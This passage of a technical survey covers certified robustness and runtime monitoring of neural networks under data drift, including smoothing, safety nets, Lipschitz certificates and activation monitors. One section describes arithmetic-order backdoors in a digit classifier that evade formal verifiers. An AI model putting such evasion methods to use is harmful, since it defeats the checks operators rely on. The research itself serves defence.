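When the share falls from 99% to 60%, the radius shrinks by nearly 90%, but the network's answer stays the same, so an operator who sees only the label doesn't notice the change.

The radius also changes quickly at the top of the table, where a drop in the share from 99.9% to 99% shrinks it by a quarter. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that raising the share from 99% to 99.9% adds about as much radius as raising it from zero to 76%. Small changes in the share on pictures that are easy for the network therefore have a large effect on the average radius.

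Computing a new certificate for every picture also takes a long time, because the program needs many noisy copies to make a cautious lower estimate of the winning share. According to *RRISE* (2026), the standard procedure uses up to 100,000 copies of each ImageNet picture, and certifying 50,000 pictures takes over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. That is nearly two minutes per picture, which is far too slow for a moving car.

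Using fewer copies takes less computation, but the cautious estimate then reduces the radius by the largest proportion for drifted pictures. With 1,000 copies and 99.9% confidence, an observed share of 99% still gives a radius of about 0.99, while an observed share of 60% gives only about 0.07, roughly half the value in the table. *RRISE* replaces the sampling with a second network that predicts its result, and corrects the predictions with a one-time conformal calibration. That calibration is guaranteed only for pictures like those used to make it, so *RRISE* reintroduces a condition that drift can break.

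### How much fog and frost take away

Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021) appear to have made the first systematic measurement, in *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*. They tested three kinds of smoothed classifier: those trained on noisy images, as Cohen and colleagues proposed; SmoothAdv, which adds adversarial examples to the training; and MACER, which trains directly for a larger certified radius. They used CIFAR-10-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption to the CIFAR-10 test images at five strengths, and certified 500 images for each kind and strength, with σ = 0.25.

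They measured the average certified radius, counting a wrong answer as a radius of zero. They grouped the corruptions by spatial frequency, which is how rapidly a change varies from pixel to pixel. For the classifier trained only on noisy pictures, the average radius fell by 6% for high-frequency corruptions such as static, 23% for the middle group, which is mostly blur, and 35% for low-frequency corruptions (brightness, contrast, fog, frost and snow). At the highest strength, the low-frequency drop reached about 55%.

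The cases in that group differ widely in their averages over all five strengths. The middle column gives the results of a remedy the team proposed. The ImageNet classifier used σ = 0.5, so its radii can be compared only with one another.

| Pictures | CIFAR-10, noise training | CIFAR-10, FourierMix and consistency penalty | ImageNet, noise training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No corruption | 0.461 | 0.535 | 0.600 |
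| Brightness | 0.439 | 0.517 | 0.419 |
| Snow | 0.394 | 0.477 | 0.148 |
| Frost | 0.347 | 0.432 | 0.170 |
| Fog | 0.187 | 0.275 | 0.013 |
| Contrast | 0.137 | 0.220 | 0.027 |
| Average of all 15 corruptions | 0.363 | 0.460 | 0.256 |

Slightly brightening a CIFAR-10 picture moves it out of the usual boxes, but if each new picture is certified, the average certificate is only 5% smaller, as the brightness row shows. Frost reduces the average by 25%, fog by 59% and low contrast by 70%. On ImageNet, fog reduces the average radius by 98%.

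Sun and colleagues blame the training noise. Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies, while natural photographs contain very little signal at high frequencies. Training with such noise therefore mainly teaches a network to tolerate rapid changes from pixel to pixel. To test this, they added one wave pattern at a time to each picture, keeping every altered picture at the same straight-line distance from its original. The average radius was below 0.3 for all three kinds of classifier at low-to-middle frequencies, but stayed large at high frequencies.

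This is good evidence, but frequency cannot explain everything, because a change in brightness varies very slowly across a picture but does little harm. Fog and low contrast also compress the picture's values into a narrower range. The noise that smoothing adds stays the same size, so it probably hides more of the remaining detail.

The team also argues that the corrupted pictures are not too difficult in themselves, because networks trained to resist attacks or corruptions without any certificate kept high accuracy in every group and at every strength. This shows that the pictures are still recognisable, but it compares those networks' accuracy with the certified networks' radius. A smoothed classifier can lose most of its radius without changing a single answer, so the comparison doesn't show that certified networks are worse at recognising foggy pictures.

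FourierMix, the proposed remedy, creates extra training pictures by altering all of a picture's frequencies in similar proportion, and blends them with shifted or rotated copies. Combined with a penalty for classifying variants of the same picture differently, it raised the average radius on CIFAR-10-C by 27%. The radius also rose on uncorrupted pictures, so the share lost to corruption fell only from 21% to 14%. Most of the gain seems to come from enforcing consistency, since noise training with a simpler consistency penalty reached an average radius of 0.439 without FourierMix, while FourierMix alone reached 0.388. Fog still reduces the improved classifier's radius by about half.

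Adjusting the network to drifted pictures after training did not help. The certificate requires a fixed network, which rules out continual adjustment, so the team adjusted the network once, on 500 unlabelled pictures of each corruption. The average radius fell slightly, from 0.363 to about 0.356, with either of two standard methods. The team suspects that 500 pictures are too few.

Newer smoothing systems often clean each noisy copy with a diffusion model (an image generator that works by removing noise) before classifying it. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports that this step can itself create a shift. When the model misestimates the noise, the classifier receives images unlike those it was trained on, and certified accuracy at large radii falls. Training on the worst estimation errors improved the results. The experiments did not include drift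 in the incoming images, which could make these errors worse.

### Why a later study found a much smaller fall

Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) came to a more hopeful conclusion in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*. They used PACS, a collection of photographs, artworks, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. They trained smoothed classifiers on three styles and certified them on the fourth. The average certified radius was only about 6% smaller on the unseen style. Certificates against rotation, scaling and other geometric changes also carried over.

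Much of the disagreement may come from the metric. Alhamoud and colleagues describe their average as covering only correctly classified pictures, so it would leave out the pictures drift harmed most, those it caused the network to get wrong. Their appendix allows a rough conversion. On single pictures with added noise of 0.25, networks trained with noise were right 91.4% of the time in familiar styles and 75.1% in the unseen one. If the unseen style has 82% as many right answers, with radii 94% as large, an average that counts errors as zero falls by about 23%, close to the 21% that Sun and colleagues found over all 15 corruptions.

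The conversion depends on reading the description literally, which may be a mistake because both teams cite the same earlier work for the measure. But if the 6% figure already counts errors as zero, the correct answers in the unseen style would need radii about 14% larger than in familiar styles, which seems less likely.

Pretraining could explain some of the rest. In their attack experiments, Alhamoud and colleagues started from networks already trained on ImageNet, and probably did the same for the certificates. Their networks also learned from three styles of picture, while the CIFAR-10 classifiers learned from one kind. The general strength of the network matters too, since a vision transformer had larger radii in the unseen style than the older ResNet-50.

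The type of drift probably matters most. A sketch keeps an object's outlines, for example, while fog weakens them. How different the pictures look is a poor predictor of how well certificates carry over. Photographs were the style least like the others by a standard measure of similarity, yet certificates carried over to them best. When the same team trained a network on tissue images from several hospitals and certified it on images from an unseen hospital, certified accuracy fell four times as much as on PACS.

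An even larger fall occurs when drift reverses a shortcut that the network has learned. In *Certified Causal Defense with Generalizable Robustness*, Qiao, Yin and colleagues (2024) trained a network to tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. The digits were red or green, and colour was a strong clue to the answer in training, but the test pictures reversed that link. Accuracy was 21%, against 72% on digits without colour, and the average radius was 0.07, against 0.37. Dividing radius by accuracy gives an average of about 0.33 for each right answer, against 0.51, a drop of about a third. The rest of the fall came from errors. Qiao and colleagues propose training on several data sources so that the network relies on features whose link to the answer is the same in all of them. Their guarantee assumes that this link also holds in the new data.

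Randomness in training adds further uncertainty. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) compares networks that differ only in the random numbers used in training. Their certified robustness varied by more than the improvements many papers report. On MNIST, networks that did well on one test set tended to do well on another, but this tendency was weak on images used to identify frost on Mars. A 6% difference from a single training run is therefore weak evidence.

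For networks trained with interval bounds, *CTBENCH* (2024) measured accuracy on corrupted MNIST digits but not certified radii. Certified training showed some promise on corruptions that ordinary training handles badly, but the paper calls the link between certified robustness and performance on unfamiliar data "not yet clear".

The most striking figures from Alhamoud and colleagues come from a separate experiment that did not involve certificates. They trained networks on adversarial examples and then attacked them with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, which could change each colour value by up to 2/255. On PACS, accuracy under attack fell from 76.0% on pictures in familiar styles to 56.7% on those in the unseen style. On TerraIncognita, which contains photographs of wild animals taken by automatic cameras at different sites, it fell from 52.9% to 4.0%.

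Part of the TerraIncognita fall is ordinary error, since accuracy without an attack dropped from 71.6% to 27.5%. But of the answers that were right before the attack, 74% stayed right under attack at familiar sites and only about 14% did at the unseen site. On PACS, the corresponding shares were 82% and 75%. True robustness may be lower, because a different attack could succeed where this one failed.

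### A stable answer can be wrong

A certificate shows that an answer is stable, but the answer can still be wrong, and the input can be unlike anything in the training data. This is easy to miss in experiments, because the experimenters know the labels and give wrong answers a radius of zero. A deployed system has no labels, so it certifies whichever class the network predicts. In the test with reversed colours, such a system would have certified many of the 79% of answers that were wrong.

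In *Position*, a paper on certificates and security, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) define the certified radius as a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input that gets a different answer from the model. If the model's current answer is wrong, a large radius means that small changes to the input won't correct it. An adversarial example can also have a valid certificate.

The simplest case is a classifier that ignores its input and always gives the same class a winning share of 75%. With σ = 0.5, every picture gets a certified radius of 0.34, so the certificates contain no information about the pictures.

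Even the average radius, which counts errors as zero, can reward such behaviour. Sun, Mao and colleagues compare two classifiers on a task with two equally common classes. One always gives the same answer, and the other is right on 90% of the noisy copies of every picture. With σ = 1 and 100,000 copies of each picture, the constant classifier has an average radius of about 1.9, because it is right on half the pictures and each of those gets the largest radius possible with that many copies. The other classifier has an average radius of about 1.3, although it gets every picture right.

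Drift in the relation between inputs and correct answers does not affect a certificate. After a new strain of a disease appears, a network still gives the same blood values the same diagnosis and certified radius, even if that diagnosis is now wrong.

On familiar data, however, stable answers are more often correct. In *Understanding ReLU Network Robustness Through Test Set Certification Performance*, Franco, Lorenz and colleagues (2024) ran a verifier on small traffic-sign networks without showing it the labels. Before certification, the networks classified about 90% of all test pictures correctly and 8% incorrectly. Keeping only the answers that were provably stable in a narrow box left correct answers for about 80% of all test pictures and wrong answers for 2%. This is why some engineers use certificates as a run-time filter.

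Franco and colleagues then distorted the pictures. For an ordinarily trained convolutional network, the last column shows roughly how often a randomly chosen correct answer was stable in a wider box than a randomly chosen wrong one. Chance would give 50%.

| Test pictures | Right answers | Right answer more stable than wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Undistorted | 92.7% | 86% |
| Blurred | 91.7% | 80% |
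| Rotated by up to 30° | 63.8% | 69% |
| Shrunk, to as little as a tenth of their size | 38.6% | 51% |

As drift makes errors more common, the certificate becomes less useful for spotting them. On the shrunken signs it was useless.

### Inputs far from the training data

An input that resembles nothing in the training data might be expected to get a small radius, since the network has no basis for an answer. Franco and colleagues prove that for ReLU networks the opposite happens if the input is far enough away. Their argument builds on earlier work by Hein and colleagues:

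1. A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions, and is linear within each.
2. A straight line outward from the origin eventually enters a region that it never leaves.
3. In that region, the top class's lead over the others grows in proportion to the distance travelled.
4. A box of fixed size can change the scores only by a fixed amount, so the lead eventually becomes too large for any point in the box to overturn.

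The proof assumes that no two classes have identical weights in the last region and that the whole box fits inside it.

In the two-unit network from the worked example, an input far from the original data can have a much larger certificate than one at the centre of that data. Suppose the network classifies each input as positive or negative by the sign of y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). At the drifted point (0.5, −0.1), both units are on, so y = 2x₂ and the answer is "negative". The answer changes only where x₂ reaches zero, which is 0.1 away. At (5, −1), ten times as far out in the same direction, that distance is 1, and at (500, −100) it is 100. A certified box around (0.5, 0.5), the centre of the original square, can have a half-width of at most 0.5.

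Smoothing behaves similarly. Far enough from the training data, the added noise almost never changes the network's prediction, so the certified radius approaches its maximum.

Camera pictures cannot be arbitrarily far from the training data, because every pixel value lies between 0 and 1. Franco and colleagues acknowledge that real images are unlikely to meet the conditions of their theorem, so they also tested networks on real pictures of unfamiliar things. One traffic-sign network had extra training on unrelated photographs to lower its confidence on anything that is not a sign. A randomly chosen sign was certified stable in a wider box than a randomly chosen CIFAR-10 picture only about 19% of the time, so the box was usually wider for the CIFAR-10 animals and vehicles. On the same network, detectors designed to spot unfamiliar pictures ranked such pairs correctly at least about 98% of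 the time.

The verifier did better on other networks, ranking the pair correctly 55% to 72% of the time for traffic-sign networks trained in three other ways, and 78% to 94% of the time for networks trained on digits. The link between certificates and familiarity thus depends on the network and the data, and an operator can't know in advance how it will behave under a new drift. Franco and colleagues recommend running a separate detector alongside the certificate.

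Cullen and colleagues argue that the only reliable signal is a missing certificate. A missing certificate is a good reason to distrust an answer, but it doesn't show that the input is unfamiliar. On the traffic-sign network with extra training, certificates were missing more often for genuine signs than for pictures of animals.

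## Run-time checks that test a proof's conditions exactly

A proof over a region covers every input that meets its stated condition, even an unfamiliar one, so it can be used even though certificates are an unreliable guide to familiarity. Sometimes a program can test the condition directly. A run-time monitor that does so has a miss rate of zero by construction, so nobody has to estimate that rate from data that may later drift.

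For the two-unit network, four comparisons show whether a new input pair lies in the square that the proof covers. The check rejects every input outside the square, including many that the network handles well, such as (0.9, 0.9).

### A lookup table for the unproved boxes

Refusing an input is only useful if something else can answer. ACAS Xu is a convenient case because engineers trained its networks to copy a lookup table, and the table defines the right advice. Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, kept the parts of the table that a network had not provably learned:

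1. The values at which the table stores its entries cut the input space into boxes.
2. For each box, a verifier works out which advisories the network can give anywhere inside it.
3. If the table gives each of those advisories at some corner of the box, the network may answer there.
4. Otherwise, the system stores the box together with its table entries. The stored part is called a safety net.
5. In flight, a small program finds out whether the current encounter lies in a stored box. If it does, the table answers, and if not, the network does.

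In 87% of the boxes, the table gives a single advisory, so the network must give the same one. The rest lie on the borders between advisories, and there the network may give any advisory found at a corner of the box, so the guarantee is slightly weaker than exact agreement.

The team fixed both aircraft's speeds and considered only encounters with no time remaining before loss of vertical separation, which left 304,000 three-dimensional boxes. A fast verifier took about a quarter of an hour per network, and slower, exact ones took another 48 to 63 hours on the boxes it could not decide. Letting the speeds vary gives 121 times as many boxes, which would take eight to ten months on the same machine at the same rate.

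*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two networks that Damour and colleagues selected agreed with the table in 95.4% and 95.8% of cases. The published sizes of the safety net imply that the table has to serve about 2% of boxes or less, but those sizes are inconsistent with one another.

Christensen and colleagues also rebuilt the design for HCAS, which advises turns, and VCAS, which advises climbs and descents. Both are simplified, open-source systems related to ACAS Xu. They ran each network on every point of the table's grid and stored the points where it was wrong.

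| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs to each network | 3 | 4 |
| Grid points, all networks together | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Share served by the networks | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Share served by the table | 0.35% | 2.23% |
| Memory for the networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Memory for the stored table entries | 1.5 MiB | 221.4 MiB |
| Time per advisory on an ordinary processor | 20 microseconds | 46 microseconds |

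Both systems would fit on a recent flight computer with 512 MB of memory, whereas the full ACAS Xu table needs at least 4 GiB. They also answer far faster than the required once per second. In VCAS the stored exceptions use 99% of the memory, but a more compact file format could shrink the whole system to an estimated 20 MiB. These sizes don't apply to the real ACAS Xu, because HCAS fixes both speeds, and a grid over the full range of encounters would have about 1.2 billion points per network instead of 53,792.

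The guarantee of 100% agreement covers only the grid points. In use, the system rounds each encounter to the nearest point before consulting the network or the table. HCAS has 41 values for the direction of the other aircraft, which are 9 degrees apart if they are evenly spaced, so rounding can shift the direction by up to 4.5 degrees. For an aircraft 10,000 feet away, that is a sideways error of nearly 800 feet. The original tables interpolate between grid points, so the rebuilt system can give different advice there. Damour and colleagues avoid this problem because each of their proofs covers a whole box, but those proofs take much longer.

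Rounding inputs to a grid makes proofs about such networks easy, because it leaves a finite number of inputs to check. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) proposes rounding for that reason. A program evaluates the network once at every grid point and can then check any number of specifications against the results.

A share of 99.65% also makes the network look better than it is, because it counts every grid point equally. Many of the points represent distant aircraft, for which the right advice is nearly always "clear of conflict". *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) compared ACAS Xu networks with the table state by state and found that the networks were weakest where correct advice matters most. The table therefore probably supplies the advice in dangerous encounters more often than the averages suggest.

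A system can also check the network's output and change any output that breaks a specification. *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (2021) does this for the ten ACAS Xu specifications. Of the 45 original networks, 36 violated at least one specification that applied to them. After the correction, all 45 were provably safe, but only in the sense that their outputs met the specifications. Katz and colleagues had already shown that 35 networks violated one of the ten, and people then judged those networks' behaviour acceptable. That specification probably accounts for most of the 36 violations, so the correction may replace acceptable advice in those cases.

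### Why images are different

A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values with 256 levels each, so there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible images. No computer can try them all or store the exceptions.

The lack of a reference for the right answers is at least as serious a problem. Engineers can check an ACAS Xu network on every input because the table supplies the right answer for each one. For photographs, the right answers exist only for pictures that people have labelled, and there is no table to use instead when the network has not been proved correct.

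It is easy to check whether an input, even an image, lies in the region a proof covers. But a check against the boxes that Geng and colleagues studied would reject every MNIST test image. A check against the activation pattern in their proof for the digit 1 would accept 84% of test images of a 1. The other 16% would have to be classified another way, even before any drift.

### A certificate for each answer from a single bound

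Another approach is to prove a fact that holds for every possible input, such as a limit on how fast the network's output can change as its input changes. Such a proof still applies when the data drifts.

Suppose a network's highest output exceeds its second-highest by 1.2, and this gap provably changes by at most 4 for each unit of distance the input moves. The input would have to move at least 1.2/4 = 0.3 before the two outputs could be equal, so the certified radius is 0.3. With more than two classes, the program repeats the division for each other class and keeps the smallest result. If the radius is below a threshold chosen in advance, the system abstains.

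The bound comes from the weights. Each layer can stretch the distance between two inputs by at most some factor, and a ReLU never increases a distance, so the product of the layers' factors bounds how much the whole network can stretch it. In the two-unit network, the sum and difference together stretch every distance by √2, and the final subtraction stretches it by at most √2, so the bound is 2. If the network classifies inputs by the sign of y, the certified radius is |y|/2.

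| Input | y | Certified radius | True distance to where y reaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| (0.5, −0.1) | −0.2 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| (0.1, 0.9) | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

The radius is exact for the first two inputs. It is too small for (0.1, 0.9) because y changes more slowly there, while the bound has to hold where y changes fastest. The second row, the drifted input from the earlier example, gets a valid certificate even though its output is wrong, because the certificate guarantees only that the answer is stable.

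In larger networks the product often greatly overestimates how much the network can stretch a distance. If each of six layers can stretch some distance by a factor of 2, the bound is 64, even if the six layers never all stretch the same direction that much. A gap of 1.2 then yields a radius of only 0.019. Engineers therefore have to train the network to keep the bound small. Leino and colleagues' globally robust networks (2021) are trained this way and have an extra output for abstaining. The "abstain" score is the runner-up's score plus the threshold times the bound. With a threshold of 0.25 and a bound of 4, it is 1.0 above the runner-up's score, so the network gives its top answer if that answer leads by 1.2. If fog reduces the lead to 0.8, the network abstains.

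Such a certificate adds very little computation at run time. A program computes the bound once, and each new input then needs only one ordinary run of the network and a few multiplications, whereas randomized smoothing runs the network on many noisy copies of each input.

However, the bound must never be too low. Programs often estimate a layer's largest stretching factor by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the weights, which approaches the true value from below. A program that stops early might use 3.8 instead of 4 and report a radius of 0.316 instead of 0.3. A machine-checked proof that the certifying program is correct can rule out such mistakes, and certifiers with such proofs appeared in 2025.

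### Repeating the proof as inputs change

When no single bound is tight enough, the system can run a verifier on each new input. Wei and Liu (2021), in *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates*, observe that successive problems are usually similar. For example, a camera's next frame resembles the last one, and a small update leaves most of a network's behaviour unchanged. They propose three ways to reduce the work of verification: branch management (avoiding repeated computation), perturbation tolerance (accepting small changes) and incremental computation (reusing earlier results).

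The two-unit network shows why an old proof can still apply after a small change. Interval arithmetic proved that y is at least 0.6 on the square around (0.5, 0.5). If the square moves by a distance of 0.1, y can fall by at most 2 × 0.1 = 0.2, so it is still at least 0.4 everywhere on the moved square. No new proof is needed until the square has moved by 0.3, when this lower bound reaches 0.

Wei and Liu report speed-ups of up to 100 times, but even that may be too slow. ACAS Xu has to give advice every second. A proof that takes 116 seconds, the time limit for ACAS Xu in the 2026 competition, would still take more than a second with a 100-fold speed-up. It could then finish after the system had acted, when it would be of little use for that action.

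### Checking a controller's certificate along its path

Controllers need a guarantee about sequences of actions. One common form is a barrier function B, which assigns a number to every state of the system. (Researchers call B a certificate too, but it covers the system's motion, not a neighbourhood of one input.) It has to satisfy three conditions:

1. B is zero or positive in every state where the system may start.
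2. B is negative in every unsafe state.
3. Wherever B is zero or positive, the motion satisfies dB/dt + α(B) ≥ 0, where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0.

The third condition lets B fall while it is positive but not when it reaches zero. A system that starts with B at or above zero therefore never enters an unsafe state. In many recent designs, B is a neural network, and proving the conditions for all states takes far more computation as the number of dimensions grows. A grid with 100 values in each of six dimensions has 10¹² points, while a single path through the same space needs only about 100.

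Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, therefore check the conditions only near the path that the system is taking. At each time step, their monitor does the following:

1. It reads the current state and computes a region that contains every state the system could reach within a set time. This needs a model of the system's motion and limits on the control inputs, but not the controller itself.
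2. If the region contains no unsafe state, the monitor lets the system continue.
3. Otherwise, it searches between the current state and an unsafe one for a place where B is zero.
4. It finds the piece of the state space around that place in which no ReLU in B switches on or off. B is linear there, so the conditions become simple inequalities.
5. It checks this piece, then the neighbouring pieces that differ by one ReLU, and continues outward along the boundary as far as the reachable region extends.
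6. If any check fails, it raises an alarm and a fallback can take over.

The method comes with a theorem about timing. Suppose the monitor reads the state every ε seconds and the fallback needs h seconds of warning. If each check covers the next 2ε + h seconds and finishes in less than ε seconds, then a positive result guarantees that the conditions hold along the actual path for at least the next h seconds. For a vehicle that takes 3 seconds to stop and a monitor that runs every 0.1 seconds, each check has to cover the next 3.2 seconds.

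Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulated satellite approaching another. The state has six numbers, three for position and three for velocity, and the controller acts every 0.1 seconds. An ordinary verifier proved the two smallest barrier networks correct in 50 and 253 seconds. On a network with eight layers of 16 units, it ran for over two hours without a result. The monitor found violations of that network's conditions during operation.

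For a network with 16 layers, which the ordinary verifier had refuted in six seconds, the number of alarms depended heavily on how far ahead the monitor checked. It raised an alarm in 5 of 323 runs with a horizon of 4 seconds, and in 181 with a horizon of 20 seconds. A longer horizon gives more warning, but the reachable region then includes more states that the satellite will never visit, so many of the 181 alarms may have been unnecessary. With the 4-second horizon, most runs had no alarm because the barrier function, though flawed, was good enough for the states they could reach in that time.

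The average check took less than 16 milliseconds, well within the 100 available, but the theorem requires every check to finish on time. Henzinger and colleagues warn that checks may take longer near the boundary of the safe region, where a late alarm would be most dangerous. The guarantee also depends on an accurate model of the satellite's motion. If a thruster has weakened since engineers measured it, the real satellite may leave the region that the monitor checked.

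### The program that runs differs from the function in the proof

All these checks can fail even without drift, because most proofs assume exact arithmetic but the computer running the network rounds after each operation. The result therefore depends on how many digits the computer keeps and the order in which it adds.

For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 1, but a computer that works from left to right in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic gets 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic it gets 1. If it subtracts 2²⁴ from 2²⁴ before adding 1, it gets 1 in both.

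Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used such sums to hide a backdoor from verifiers. They added a unit that computes such a sum to a network that classifies handwritten digits. The unit's output depends on how the computer does its arithmetic and activates a part of the network that changes the predictions. One version classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic.

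Other versions responded to the order of addition, which software often changes to run faster. One of them, run with the same program on the same graphics processor, got 0.11% of images right when it processed them one at a time and 98.11% when it processed them in batches of ten. An operator could test the network in batches, then deploy it on single images and get almost every answer wrong.

The team then ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on 100 images. None reliably detected the backdoor that depends on precision. All of them also missed a second backdoor, which adds 512 ones to a very large number and then subtracts that number. The result is 512 or 0, depending on the order of the operations. This second backdoor did not activate in any of the eight environments the team tried, so its danger is more theoretical. β-CROWN, a component of the tool that won the 2026 competition,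 was among the verifiers that failed.

These networks contain deliberate backdoors. In an honestly trained network, rounding usually changes the outputs very little, so it matters mainly when two outputs are almost equal. An engineer could subtract an allowance for rounding from the gap before computing a certified radius. With an allowance of 0.0001, the radius in the earlier example falls from 0.3 to 0.299975. But someone has to prove that the allowance is large enough for the particular network and computer, and the backdoors show that no small allowance works for every network.

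The 2026 verification competition changed what counts as a counterexample when rounding could decide the matter. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the specification by a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. Ladner and colleagues describe the new rule, which requires the counterexample's input to meet the specification's conditions exactly. The organisers compute the output with a fixed version of standard software. If that output also meets the conditions exactly, the counterexample counts against any tool that claimed a proof. If it misses by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found it still gets full points, but the others lose nothing. The organisers admit that this is a compromise, since their reference program also rounds and the verdict on a very close case could differ on another computer.

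A verifier can account for rounding if the computer always performs the same operations in the same order. Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic is sound for the deployed network if it uses the same order, precision and rounding rules as the computer. When the order can vary, the verifier has to find the worst order, a task they suspect is computationally intractable in general.

For small grids, the simplest solution is to test the deployed program itself. Christensen and colleagues check every grid point by running the network and comparing the answers, which requires no theory of rounding. The result applies only to the computer used, but engineers can repeat the check on the flight computer. At the speed measured on a workstation, checking all 36.5 million VCAS points would take about half an hour.

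*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) offers a more general approach based on Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. It defines a network once and interprets that definition in exact arithmetic, rounded arithmetic or intervals. Lean then checks the results of outside verifiers against the same definition. This also guards against errors in converting a network between file formats, which can leave the verifier working on a slightly different network. However, the proofs do not cover the fast code for graphics processors, so a gap remains for networks that rely on it.

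### What acceptance guarantees and what refusals cost

For the inputs it accepts, an exact check restores the full guarantee, provided its own assumptions hold:

| Check | What acceptance guarantees | What else has to be true | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership in a proved region | The specified property | The sensors report the real input, and the program matches the proof | Proofs before use, and memory for exceptions |
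| Bound on the rate of change | A stable answer within the radius | The bound and the arithmetic are right | Restrictive training and abstentions |
| New proof for each input | Whatever the verifier proves there | The proof finishes in time | Computation during use |
| Barrier check along the path | Valid barrier conditions for the next h seconds | The model of motion is right, and every check finishes in time | Computation and early alarms |

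A monitor that rejected every input would also satisfy these guarantees, so their usefulness depends on how many inputs the monitor accepts, which drift tends to reduce. In HCAS and VCAS, a rejection does little harm because the system can immediately look up the right answer in the stored table. A camera system has no such table, so its safety after a rejection depends on a fallback that may be much less capable.

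## Detectors that estimate whether an input is familiar

Engineers have no exact test for many of the things they would like to check about a camera's pictures. For example, an error rate measured before deployment holds only if new pictures come from the same source as the test pictures, and nobody can write that condition as inequalities for a program to evaluate. *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* (Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, 2025) explains that monitors for deep networks therefore have to watch surrogates, measurable quantities that tend to change when the system goes wrong.

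An out-of-distribution detector scores how unlike the training data each input is and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. Engineers can only estimate its miss rate, using examples of drift they have collected, and later drift may differ from those examples.

### Activation patterns as alarms

Activation patterns, which Geng and colleagues used as specifications, can also serve as alarms. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, build such a monitor after the network has finished training:

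1. Choose a ReLU layer near the output, where units tend to respond to features of objects and not to single pixels.
2. Run all the training images through the network and keep those it classifies correctly.
3. For each of these images, write 1 for every unit with a positive output and 0 for every other unit. The resulting string is the image's pattern.
4. Store the patterns, with a separate set for each class.
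5. Add every pattern that differs from a stored one in at most γ places.
6. In use, compute the new image's pattern and look it up in the set for the class that the network predicts. If it is missing, raise an alarm.

If the only stored pattern is 001, a tolerance of γ = 1 adds 101, 011 and 000. The sets grow quickly with γ. For 21 units and γ = 3, each stored pattern adds 1,561 others, out of about 2.1 million possible patterns. Cheng and colleagues keep the sets in binary decision diagrams, a compact format in which a lookup takes at most one step per unit. The format becomes impractical beyond about 200 units, so in large layers they monitor only the units with the most influence on the class score.

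The team chose γ by trying several values on labelled images that the network had not trained on. For traffic signs, they built a monitor for the stop sign only, and it covered 21 of the layer's 84 units.

| Task | γ | Images that raise an alarm | Alarms that are real misclassifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% |
| MNIST digits | 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% |
| MNIST digits | 2 | 0.60% | 31.66% |
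| Stop sign | 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% |
| Stop sign | 1 | 15.00% | 19.44% |
| Stop sign | 2 | 7.08% | 41.17% |
| Stop sign | 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% |

With γ = 3, the stop-sign monitor raised an alarm on 4.58% of normal images, and the network had misclassified 54.54% of those flagged images. That is impressive for a network that is wrong on only 3.27% of traffic signs overall, but the sample was probably tiny. All the stop-sign percentages fit a set of 240 images, which would mean 11 alarms, 6 of them on misclassified images. The 95% confidence interval for the true share of alarms that are misclassifications would then be about 23% to 83%.

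A larger tolerance also makes the monitor miss more errors. On MNIST, the alarms became more trustworthy as γ rose from 0 to 2, but the share of the network's errors they covered fell from about 69% to 16%. These shares are the product of the two columns divided by the network's error rate of 1.19%.

None of these images had drifted. Cheng and colleagues suggest that frequent unseen patterns would alert developers to a shift in the data, which is plausible, but their experiments don't test it. They also claim, correctly, a guarantee that any pattern the monitor reports as unseen is absent from the stored set. This may help with certification, but it concerns only the training data, and a drifted image can still produce a familiar pattern and a wrong answer.

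### Ranges of values, and a proof that depends on them

An on-off pattern ignores how strongly each unit responds. In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) record ranges of values instead. For each class, their program collects a layer's outputs on correctly classified training images, groups similar outputs, and records each unit's lowest and highest values within each group. Each group's ranges form a box around unit outputs, not pixels. The program raises an alarm if a new image's outputs fall outside every box for its predicted class.

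Checking an input against a box takes only two comparisons per unit. Monitoring four layers with boxes took about 2 seconds for 10,000 MNIST images, compared with 17 seconds for monitoring on-off patterns in a single layer. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) also uses boxes instead of more complicated shapes, largely because they need less computation. Henzinger and colleagues tried octagons, which capture some relations between units, but boxes in four layers caught more unfamiliar images with fewer false alarms.

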